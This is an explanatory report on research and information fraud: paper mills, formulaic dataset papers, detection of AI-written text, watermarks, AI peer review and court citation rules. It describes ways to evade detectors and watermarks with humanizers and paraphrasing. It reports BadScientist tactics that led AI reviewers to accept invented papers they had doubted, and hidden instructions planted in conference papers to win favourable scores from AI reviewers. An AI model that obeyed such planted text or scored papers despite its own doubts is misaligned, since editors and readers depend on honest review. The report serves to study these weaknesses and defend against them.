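A paper mill typically advertises a paper's topic and lets buyers choose a place in the list of authors. Anna Abalkina's *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) examines a Russian mill called International Publisher. An established researcher writes the article and keeps one place, and the company sells the other two or three for 180 to 5,000 euros each. To limit its costs, the company commissions the manuscript only after selling some of the places. It offered about 2,000 papers in nearly three years for a total of $6.5 million, or about $3,250 per paper.

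Some paper mills operate almost openly. International Publisher lists official partners and held a seminar on rapid publication at Moscow State University in 2016, according to For Better Science (2025).

Richardson, Hong and Abalkina collected 18,710 advertisements for *BuyTheBy* (2026) from seven businesses in seven countries that sell authorship of papers. The median price was $788 to be first author and $420 to be fifth. One business noticed that researchers were monitoring it and added 17,763 fake contracts to its website, with titles adapted from published articles. The researchers could identify the fake contracts because each had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

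In the advertisements, mills effectively admit that they sell authorship. This does not prove that the research is false, since a mill could sell a stranger a place on a sound paper. The researchers did not try to match the advertisements to published articles, and to protect their clients, mills often change a paper's text after advertising it.

Mills also need journals to accept the papers. Some pose as real scientists to act as peer reviewers, using email addresses that closely resemble the genuine ones. Others appear to have help from editors. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined 276,956 articles in the journal *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each one. It looked for editors who had accepted, more often than chance would explain, papers that the journal later retracted or that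 readers criticised on the website PubPeer. It also looked for editors whose own papers went unusually often to those colleagues.

Forty-five editors, or 0.25 percent of the total, handled 1.3 percent of the journal's articles but 30.2 percent of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. Editors in one group sent most of their submissions to one another. The journal has since retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. The statistical pattern alone only suggests that the editors acted deliberately, but the journal's findings strengthen that inference.

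The same team found 2,213 articles connected by duplicated images. Articles that shared images tended to appear at about the same time and from the same publishers, as one would expect if mills produce papers in batches from a shared set of images. Journals had retracted only 34 percent of the connected articles.

Paper mills switch to other journals when one becomes unusable. In January 2018, a business called ARDA listed 14 journals in which it could guarantee publication, and in March 2024 it listed 86. When the index Scopus dropped several of them, ARDA removed them from its website and added others. Many articles in the listed journals were unrelated to the journal's subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care.

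Some doctors and scientists have admitted to misconduct in surveys. In a survey from 2022 and 2023, which Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7 percent of medical residents at large hospitals in southwest China said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write their papers, or written papers for others. This figure covers ghostwriting as well as fabrication. In a 2002 survey of scientists with US government funding, at most 0.5 percent admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years.

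Mill papers can also reach decision-makers. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A citation does not mean that a guideline's advice depended on the paper, and a suspected mill paper may not involve AI.

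### The surge of formulaic papers

AI could help paper mills most where the data already exist. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines and interviews about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the results, and free software can extract them automatically. A researcher or a mill can then choose a possible cause and a disease, test whether they are associated, and have a language model write up the result in a standard format.

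The most recent survey covers more than 700 variables, which can form about 245,000 pairs. If none of them were related, testing every pair at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce about 12,000 "significant" associations by chance.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Twenty-eight of the papers reported separate associations with depression. Only 13 of these associations remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 28 hypotheses.

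*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, covered 36 health datasets. The team projected the 2014 to 2022 growth in papers forward and compared the projections with the actual counts. Nine datasets had departed sharply from their earlier trends, and together they accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. Titles had also become more alike. Among papers using a US database of deaths and diseases, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025.

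Unlike an invented trial, these papers usually use real data. A paper that reports a chance association as a discovery is misleading, but its author may believe it. Suchak and colleagues do not attribute any individual paper to a paper mill, and Spick and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can hardly tell organised mass production from many individuals using language models separately. The intent behind most of these papers is therefore unknown.

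The increase also has innocent causes. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scientists who adopt these tools to draft papers produce 23.7 to 89.3 percent more of them, depending on their field and background. That much growth would not explain a fivefold or seventeenfold rise in papers using a single dataset, but it could account for some of the total. The NHANES surge was already under way in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, so chatbots cannot have started it.

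### The screening of cancer studies

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common mill papers are. The researchers trained the language model BERT to recognise them by their titles and abstracts, using 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. They then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.87 percent.

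A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of known mill papers. It does not prove fraud, because an honest author may have written in a similar style, or a mill may have copied an honest author's work.

The share of flagged papers depends on the true share of mill papers, p, and on the software's sensitivity and specificity:

share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

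In the first test, sensitivity was 87 percent and specificity was 96 percent. Since 9.87 percent of cancer papers were flagged, those values imply that about 7 percent came from mills. In a second test, on papers that image experts had identified as suspicious, sensitivity was the same but specificity was 99 percent, which raises the estimate to about 10 percent. An earlier estimate for biology and medicine as a whole was 3 percent.

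Both calculations assume that the software makes as few mistakes on ordinary papers as it did in the tests. That is doubtful, because the researchers took their genuine papers for the tests mainly from leading journals, from Scandinavia and Finland, and from highly cited work in Taiwan. If the software flagged one in ten ordinary genuine papers, those mistakes alone could account for every flag. It flagged only about 1 percent of papers from the early 2000s, which is some evidence against such a high error rate, but topics and writing styles have changed since then.

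The software may also flag papers for a national style of writing. It flagged 36 percent of papers from Chinese institutions and 2 percent of those from American ones. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90 percent of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, which suggests that it does not flag Chinese work indiscriminately. However, most of the mill papers in the tests were Chinese, so most of the missed ones would be too. The researchers included few ordinary Chinese papers among their genuine examples, and including more would test the concern more directly.

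The share of cancer research papers flagged each year rose from about 1 percent to more than 15 percent by the early 2020s, peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Most of the growth therefore came before ChatGPT. The later decline may mean that publishers were catching more mill papers, that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent ones, or that mills had switched to AI and abandoned the templates the software could recognize.

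### Was fraud already cheap?

Sceptics have long argued that language models change little because people could already produce false documents cheaply. Paper mills are evidence for this, since they grew for years without chatbots. Writing is also only part of what they sell. Customers pay to be published in a journal that their employer recognises, and a language model cannot supply a cooperative editor.

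In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments about internet rules. The New York attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted more than 7 million of the fake comments with simple software.

But many of those comments used the same wording or obviously invented names. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether a language model could avoid these flaws. Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, and submitted them through the federal website. The generated comments made up more than half of the 1,810 the government received. People who tried to tell them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Weiss did this as research, admitted the deception, and withdrew the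 comments so that they would not affect the decision.

AI saves more work in writing many different false documents than in writing a single one. Investigators have often caught paper mills through repeated phrases and shared templates, but a language model can reword each paper with little effort. AI also lets individuals do without a mill, so someone who would not pay $788 for a paper may still ask a chatbot to invent one.

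Reese Richardson, who led the study of advertisements, says in Times Higher Education's *Price of a scientific article?* (2026) that chatbots have not reduced demand for mills. They should have if customers were mainly paying for the writing, so this fits the view that mills mainly sell access and reputation. The advertisements are not conclusive, because prices vary widely between countries and change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. One Indian business more than halved its price for first authorship of a textbook between June and December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was available.

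### False experts and false credentials

Other deceivers use a real expert's name or invent an expert, rather than inventing findings. Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist in Athens, discovered an article falsely published under his name in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*. *How AI Is Supercharging Scientific Fraud* (Spredemann, 2025) reports that he then examined the journal's 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations and found signs of human involvement in only five. AI detectors can be wrong about individual articles, but Spinellis knew he had not written the one under his name. The false name is strong evidence that someone meant to deceive, though it does not identify that person.

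In 2024, the writer Ernie Smith received a copyright complaint from a supposed Arizona law firm called Commonwealth Legal. It demanded that he credit a photograph, which he had taken from a free image library, by linking to a particular website. The pictures of the firm's lawyers appeared to be AI-generated, and its address did not match a real office. The motive was probably commercial, since links from other sites can raise a website's position in search results. No court has ruled on the case, and the intent is inferred from the false identity and the demand.

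Invented health experts can reach the public through journalists. In 2025, the trade publication Press Gazette questioned whether a psychologist quoted in several British publications was real and had the stated qualifications. A reporter with an hour to get a comment may receive a fluent email and have no time to check a professional register. It is hard to tell whether AI wrote such comments, but a false qualification would mislead readers even if a person wrote them.

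Evidence about states and criminals comes partly from AI developers, which investigate suspicious accounts and publish some of the results. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described people with apparent links to North Korea who had used their models to seek remote jobs at foreign companies. Google found them drafting cover letters. Anthropic reported that some had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and then do the work. They sought the jobs to earn money for the North Korean government.

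The applicants deliberately posed as experts, and the developers had access to the conversations, so their evidence is stronger than a guess based on writing style. But the applicants lied about who they were, and the code they wrote could be sound, so these cases do not show that North Korea plants false technical reports. The campaign against security researchers that Google uncovered in 2021 does show that states had a motive to deceive experts before chatbots existed.

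Developers' reports also cannot provide a rate of deliberate misuse, because the companies choose which cases to publish and can miss both innocent-looking requests and anything people do with downloaded models.

### Why carelessness dominates the counts

Careless users leave errors that other people can check, such as fabricated references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation in which 60 of 300 sampled submissions to a leading AI conference contained at least one AI hallucination. A careful forger would cite only real papers and make the invented results agree with one another.

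Topaz's audit of medical references and Charlotin's database of court cases cannot show what share of all false material is deliberate. Both rely heavily on false references, which may expose careless errors more often than deliberate inventions. Suppose that 1,000 papers contain careless AI errors and another 1,000 contain deliberate inventions. If a search for false references exposes 400 of the careless papers and 20 of the deliberate ones, 95 percent of the papers it exposes will be careless, even though the two groups are the same size.

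Even where deception is likely, publishers tend to record only what they can document. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), the Estonian researcher Anton Sokolov says he compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records, mostly in computer science, and that misconduct directly related to authorship accounts for less than 2 percent of them. Authorship is usually sold in private, and the sale leaves no clear trace in the paper.

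A hallucinated citation does not prove that the author was honest but careless. Some forgers are careless too, and a paper mill that produces hundreds of papers may not check their references.

### Is sabotage rare or unseen?

Paper mills deceive deliberately, but most of their customers want a promotion and don't care whether doctors believe the paper. Sabotage means planting false material to change what professionals do, such as making an ineffective drug look useful or sending a security team after the wrong flaw. The lack of proven cases of sabotage involving AI could have two explanations.

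Sabotage may be rare. A fabricated trial may take months to publish and then influence nobody, because doctors usually want several studies before they change a treatment. A company that wants favourable evidence can design a real trial to make its drug look good, with less risk of prosecution. Hackers can often break into a network without first misleading its analysts. Invented cases are a poor way to mislead a court, because the opponent has every reason to look them up.

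The other explanation is that sabotage goes undetected. Researchers at the University of Borås in Sweden warn that AI-generated studies could be used for "evidence hacking", the strategic manipulation of what people find when they search for research. If a forger succeeds, the false study looks like an ordinary one and nobody investigates. The cases that come to light may be the clumsy ones. Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* describes suspicious submissions that editors rejected at once because each duplicated a single existing paper. Its writer suspects, without proof, that someone was using them to test an AI program, and expects papers assembled from many sources to be much harder to catch.

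The two explanations predict different results from a random audit. Investigators could pick published trials at random, obtain individual patient records and visit the hospitals. If they checked 300 trials and found no fabrication, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent. Carlisle found a much higher rate of false data among trials with patient records, which suggests that such an audit would find some, but those trials were not a random sample. An audit would also need to establish motive, because either a saboteur or a doctor who wanted a publication could have invented a trial.

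Investigators could also measure how much existing checks miss. With an editor-in-chief's consent, they could submit 100 fabricated papers to a journal and, before publication, withdraw any it accepted. The absence of known sabotage at that journal would be reassuring if the staff caught 90 of the papers, but would mean very little if they caught five. Security teams could run the same test with false threat reports, as companies already do with fake phishing emails.

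Direct evidence of motive will probably have to come from whistleblowers or internal records, such as a paper mill's customer lists, payments, or an AI developer's logs of user prompts. Until someone obtains it, the explanation that few deliberate cases are known because they are rare seems more plausible for court citations, which opponents check, than for clinical trials, whose underlying records outsiders seldom see.

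## Can software and source checks catch what readers miss?

Software can now recognise AI-written text far better than most specialists, but this does little to establish whether the text is true. Checking a document's claims against outside records is slower but more useful, although a careful forger can get past many of these checks too.

### How classifiers recognise AI writing

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here human-written and AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, started with 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* had published between 2009 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite each one, then fine-tuned a small language model to tell the originals from the rewrites. Such a classifier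 scores each text and flags those that score above a threshold the user chooses. The researchers set each classifier's threshold to flag 1 percent of human-written abstracts. Classifiers typically caught 99.9 percent of rewrites by the same model whose rewrites they had been trained on.

General-purpose chatbots have also become good at this task. In April 2025, *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?* (Sebo, 2025) reported that ChatGPT misjudged nearly half of 200 medical abstracts, 100 of which it had written. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram, a leading commercial detector, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The texts were a mixture of academic writing, peer reviews, news, essays and fiction, so the result does not apply only to professional documents. One member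 of the team works for Pangram's developer.

Nakajima and Mizuno tested an earlier version of Pangram only on scientific abstracts, and its performance depended heavily on which model had done the rewriting.

| Detector | Text | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0, first round | Medical abstracts | 49% | 47% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | 93.5% | 0.02% |
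| Pangram 3.3.2 | Abstracts rewritten by Meta's Muse-Glimmer | 20% | 0.02% |
| Pangram 4.1 | Mixed documents | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Mixed documents | 97% | 0.01% |

### What lowers their accuracy

According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with Pangram in 2026 and used the scores to reject 178 papers, 18.4 percent of the submissions, without review.

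A classifier can miss most of the text a new model writes. Classifiers trained only on text from a company's earlier models caught 99 percent of rewrites by Meta's Llama 4, but only 3.8 percent of those by Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study, and 26.6 percent of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5 differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary.

Retraining helps, but it involves a tradeoff between missed rewrites and false alarms. When the researchers ran 23 classifiers together, one for each model, the classifiers caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of the human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8 percent, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

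Accuracy also varies by field. Pangram missed 45.2 percent of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5 percent in the social sciences. In cybersecurity, Pietrzak and colleagues' detector also did worse on unfamiliar text. Researchers long lacked a public collection of fake threat reports for comparing detectors, but *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) supplies one.

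A forger can avoid detection by running the text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to sound human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested this on AI-written versions of 642 published abstracts. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4 percent of the humanized abstracts. The researchers did not check whether the humanizer had preserved the scientific meaning, so a forger might still have to correct the result.

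AI detectors are more likely to flag a researcher who openly uses AI to improve their English than a forger who uses a humanizer. When Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the results and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent, depending on when the abstracts were published. The model was told to rewrite the text, not just correct its grammar, so lighter editing may lead to fewer flags.

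Some detectors may disadvantage people writing in a second language. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that GPTZero gave AI-assisted abstracts by non-native English speakers an average score of 45 percent, compared with 31 percent for those by native speakers. Two other detectors, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, gave non-native speakers slightly lower average scores than native speakers.

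### How watermarks work

Developers can also build a hidden signal into a model's output. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes a common method. Before the model chooses each word, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Because the lists change from word to word, a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words.

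Suppose that half the vocabulary is green each time. A human author who knows nothing about the lists will use about 100 green words in a 200-word abstract, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that average, and chance would produce 130 or more green words in fewer than one in 50,000 abstracts. In a 20-word sentence, the same proportion is 13 green words, and chance produces at least that many about 13 percent of the time. A watermark can therefore identify a whole article much more reliably than a single false sentence inserted into a genuine one.

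Rewriting a text removes much of the signal that detection software looks for. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing erased Google's SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the software had detected it. The software had detected only 20 percent of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, but the test used a version from a research toolkit, so Google's own system may do better. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which detection of SynthID fell to about 50 percent after paraphrasing and 23 percent after translation.

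A forger can also use a model without a watermark. The software that adds the watermark usually runs alongside the model, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can typically switch it off. The lack of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

Watermarks can introduce false statements. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested five kinds of watermark on downloadable models answering medical exam questions. Most models chose the right answer about as often as without a watermark, but their explanations sometimes got worse. With SynthID, the share of Phi-4-14B's answers that were correct but contained faulty reasoning or another defect rose from 11.4 to 26.3 percent. Watermarked models also invented a drug called "pentaprazole", apparently a corruption of pantoprazole, which is real. The watermark probably causes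 such errors by sometimes tipping the model's choice towards a similar but wrong word. Some methods did much less damage than others.

### How much a flag reveals

Rouhizadeh and colleagues trained a medical-report classifier that was right 98 percent of the time. Suppose a tool could detect fabrication, rather than AI writing, with 98 percent sensitivity and specificity. The table shows what would happen if a publisher used it on 10,000 documents.

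| | If 1% are fabricated | If 10% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated documents flagged | 98 of 100 | 980 of 1,000 |
| Genuine documents flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 180 of 9,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 33% | 84% |

As with the journal's screening software in the earlier example, most flags fall on honest authors when fabrication is rare. The relationship is simplest in terms of odds:

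odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Here a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by 0.98 ÷ 0.02, or 49. If 1 percent of documents are fabricated, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 2. The publisher could then run a second check on the 296 flagged documents. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 96 of the 98 fabricated documents and only about 4 of the 198 genuine ones. But two classifiers that react to the same style of writing tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should examine something else, such as the references.

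Actual detectors of AI writing give worse results because honest documents often contain AI writing too. Suppose a detector that identifies AI writing perfectly checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 are fabricated and AI-written. If honest authors used AI to write 20 percent of the other 9,900, the detector would flag 2,080 documents, and fewer than 5 percent of these would be fabricated. That level of AI use is realistic in some fields. A detector described in *SnapJudge* (2026), tuned to flag only 0.01 percent of human text, flagged 17.6 percent of a sample of mathematical proofs from arXiv by August 2026.

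Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI, and the best models in the full test were right about 90 percent of the time. That question is a little closer to what an editor wants to know. But a manufacturer can make up a false trial result itself and use a chatbot only to write it up, so the idea would still be human.

### Checks on the claims themselves

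**References.** The easiest way to check a document's claims is to search for its references. Software can look up an entire list in PubMed, Crossref and similar databases within minutes. A person then needs to examine only the references it cannot find, some of which may be genuine reports and books that the databases omit. Even in Topaz's large audit, roughly 9 percent of the references labelled as fabricated were not. The search also cannot expose a false study that has been published, such as the bixonimania preprints.

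Confirming that a real source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to obtain and read the source. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do this by planting errors in recent papers, including false statements of what a cited source had found. Their own system, Skepthical, which must open the cited papers, caught 46.7 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics. Anthropic's Claude Code had access to the same papers but never retrieved one, and it caught 26.7 percent at best. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, opening the papers made no clear difference. This kind of check also assumes that the source is sound, so an accurate citation of a fabricated trial will pass.

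Some tests of a study's numbers require only the published paper. Suppose that 25 patients each rate their pain as a whole number. Their total must be a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.04. An average of 6.44 or 6.48 is possible, but 6.47 is not. Statisticians call this check the GRIM test, and an editor can do it with a calculator. However, an impossible average may be a typing error, and a forger can pass the test by inventing individual ratings and calculating the average from them.

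Journals can run much stronger statistical tests if they ask for each patient's data, as Carlisle's results suggest. But authors have to remove identifying details before sharing the records, and the journal needs someone with the skill and time to examine them. Some of the datasets that Taloni and colleagues made with ChatGPT passed every test, so an inspector may still have to visit the hospital if a trial could change treatment.

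A maintainer can check in minutes whether the function or line named in a bug report exists. If it does, the maintainer then installs the affected version on an isolated computer and runs the supplied attack, which may take hours. A crash shows that the bug is real but not that an attacker could exploit it. A run without a crash is weaker evidence, because some flaws appear only on a particular operating system or with unusual settings.

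**Threat reports.** An analyst can look for a reported attack in their own network's records, examine the malicious program, or ask another company whether it has seen the same activity. The other company must have its own evidence, because ten articles about an attack may all rely on a single blog post. If two sources are each wrong about 20 percent of the time and they investigated separately, both will be wrong about 4 percent of the time, but if one copied the other, both will be wrong about 20 percent of the time.

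Waiting for confirmation can also be risky, because a new attack may have only one witness at first and the attackers may strike again in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to take easily reversed steps, such as watching a suspicious address more closely, and to wait for better evidence before shutting anything down. Even investigators working separately can be misled if the attackers planted another group's tools.

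### Do AI reviewers help?

Human peer reviewers often miss planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Many reviewers already seem to use AI to write their reviews. The AI detector Pangram flagged 21 percent of 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

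The 2025 BadScientist experiment suggested that AI reviewers could make fraud easier. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of making invented papers persuasive, such as reporting huge improvements, choosing weak competitors for comparison, and adding impressive but meaningless statistics. Reporting huge improvements worked best. At a threshold meant to match the ICLR conference's real acceptance rate of about 32 percent, the AI reviewers accepted between a third and two-thirds of the invented papers. At a more lenient threshold, they accepted between half and four-fifths.

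Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not stop them from accepting papers they doubted. In a follow-up test, the share of papers that at least one reviewer raised concerns about rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. When the researchers asked the models only to identify fabricated papers, OpenAI's o3 flagged 98 percent of the fabricated papers but also 84 percent of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend that journals accept no flagged paper until a senior editor has examined it, which could prevent papers from being accepted on their scores alone despite reviewers' concerns.

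Newer models are better at finding specific mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. Skepthical did best in astrophysics, catching 70.6 percent of the errors, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best in machine learning, catching 81.1 percent. For most systems, less than 10 percent of the objections to the unaltered papers were clearly wrong, but objections to the mathematics were much less reliable.

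The share of errors caught depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Asked in one sentence to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 percent of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 percent. Two small models that other researchers had built to review papers caught fewer than 3 percent in either field. A journal that says only that it uses AI review therefore gives readers little idea of how many errors the review is likely to catch.

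Unlike BadScientist, this benchmark used real papers with planted errors, each of which contradicted the rest of the paper, a cited source or the rules of mathematics. An invented trial with consistent numbers and accurate citations would contain no such contradiction, so AI reviewers are likely to be most useful against careless errors and clumsy fraud.

Software checks also create a new weakness. Some papers at the 2025 ICML conference contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable scores. A human reader would not see this text, but a model that processes the whole file may follow it.

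### Establishing who vouches for a document

Provenance is a checkable record of where a document came from and who vouches for it. A digital signature is one way to provide it. The publisher's software calculates a short code from the document's contents and signs it with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the document and that nobody has changed it since.

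Signing a report takes little effort once the keys are in place, and it would stop a forger from passing off a false threat report as a well-known security company's work if readers check the signature. It would not have stopped the fake SQLite flaws, because MITRE issued their CVE numbers. A signature on those entries would have been valid and might have made them more convincing.

In cybersecurity, shared data can also carry a confidence score. STIX, the structured format for threat intelligence, has an optional field where a report's creator can rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A forger can enter 100, so recipients do better to assign their own scores based on the source's record and on independent evidence. Some intelligence teams grade the source and the information separately, so they can mark a claim as doubtful even when it comes from a normally reliable company. But scores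 based on past accuracy penalise honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can earn a high score with accurate reports before sending a false one.

Medicine's closest equivalent is trial registration. Researchers are supposed to describe a trial in a public register before the first patient joins, including how many people they plan to enrol and which result they will measure. The register records the date, so readers can see whether the researchers later changed the plan to suit the results. Registration also slows forgery. Someone who invents a two-year trial has to register it and wait two years, or register it late and explain the date. The entry may name hospitals and an ethics committee, which an editor can contact.

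But a forger who is willing to wait can still register a trial and never run it. Registration also would not have exposed the fraud at Almelo, because the trial there was real.

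## What rules have been made or proposed, and would they work?

Trial registration shows that a rule can change what researchers do. In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered clinical trials. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, rose 73 percent, from 13,153 to 22,714. Editors could check whether a trial was registered and reject the paper if it was not.

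Most rules about AI are weaker because they require people to promise something, and a liar can make the same promise. Such a rule may still be worth having if it makes liars easier to punish or careless people more careful, depending on who enforces it and how much it burdens honest users.

### Duties to verify

On 28 May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rule on signing court documents (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). Under the amended rule, in force since 15 June, the signer represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". If that is untrue, the judge can, after hearing from the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case or order the signer to pay legal fees.

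Signers already had to represent that there were good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise about citations is stricter because it has no such qualification. A lawyer who believed a chatbot's fake citation has still broken it, although the judge may impose a light penalty or none. The stricter wording also helps against deliberate liars, because the court does not have to prove that the lawyer knew a case was fake.

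The new promise covers only legal authorities, so someone who invents a witness's testimony could be held responsible only under the older promise or another law. It is also unclear whether a lawyer has "accurately cited" a real case if the name and page number are right but the lawyer misstates what the case decided.

Florida's rule applies to people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. It also burdens them most, because a lawyer with Westlaw can check a citation quickly, while a tenant fighting an eviction may have to rely on free websites and could lose the case over a mistake.

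The Florida court's main aim was to replace a patchwork of local orders, several of which made filers disclose their use of AI. Local courts can no longer require disclosure, and the state relies on verification instead. Florida's courts could already punish inaccurate filings (Workplace Privacy Report, 2026), and a columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal that a court had to write down something as obvious as lawyers' duty to rely on real cases.

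New York made a similar choice in a statewide rule that took effect on 1 June 2026. According to LexBlog (2026), the rule lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify that their filings contain nothing fabricated. A 2026 rewrite of Rule 13 from the Texas Courts also stresses the duty of lawyers and self-represented parties to verify what they file.

In England, existing professional rules require lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources. The High Court spelled this out in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which it heard together. The duty applies equally to research lawyers receive from someone else. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI. The court said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers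 must take practical measures. In future cases, judges will ask whether they did. The court also warned that deliberately putting false material before a judge could be a crime.

None of these rules assigns anyone new to check citations, so judges and opponents still have to notice invented cases, which is difficult when neither side has a lawyer. The rules for filers also don't cover a judge's own orders, such as the Mississippi ruling that cited a nonexistent case. Courts could reduce both problems by running every citation through a legal database when they receive a document and before they issue a ruling.

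It is too early to know whether the Florida and New York rules have changed what people file. American federal courts already required lawyers to certify their filings when *Mata* became famous in 2023, yet the number of recorded cases involving lawyers has risen every year since. But many more lawyers now use AI, so the certification may still have prevented some false citations.

**Journals.** Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals screen references automatically, which would make journals responsible for the check instead of authors. Each publisher decides whether to do this. The extra work should be modest. At the rate their audit found in early 2026, checking 10,000 papers would flag about 57 references, about five of which would be real.

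Screening would not catch a manufacturer that invents a trial and cites only real papers. To detect the invention, the journal would need the patients' records. Since 2018, leading medical journals have required reports of clinical trials to include a statement about data sharing, but researchers can meet this requirement by stating that they will not share. Requiring the records as a condition of publication would catch many more liars, but it would also burden honest researchers, who might need permission from patients or hospitals.

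### Duties to disclose

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells journals to have authors disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. Preprint servers commonly ask for the same disclosure, though they may exempt AI help with spelling. The European Commission's guidelines on AI for researchers, updated on 8 May 2026, stress transparency and accountability, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026).

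These policies do not stop dishonest authors, who can leave the disclosure box blank or admit only to correcting grammar. Many honest authors seem to ignore them too. In 2025, the American Association for Cancer Research reported that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use of AI in preparing manuscripts, although its journals required them to. The association also banned AI in peer review in late 2023, but the ban had a brief effect at best. Detections of AI text in reviews fell by half after the ban, then more than doubled by early 2024.

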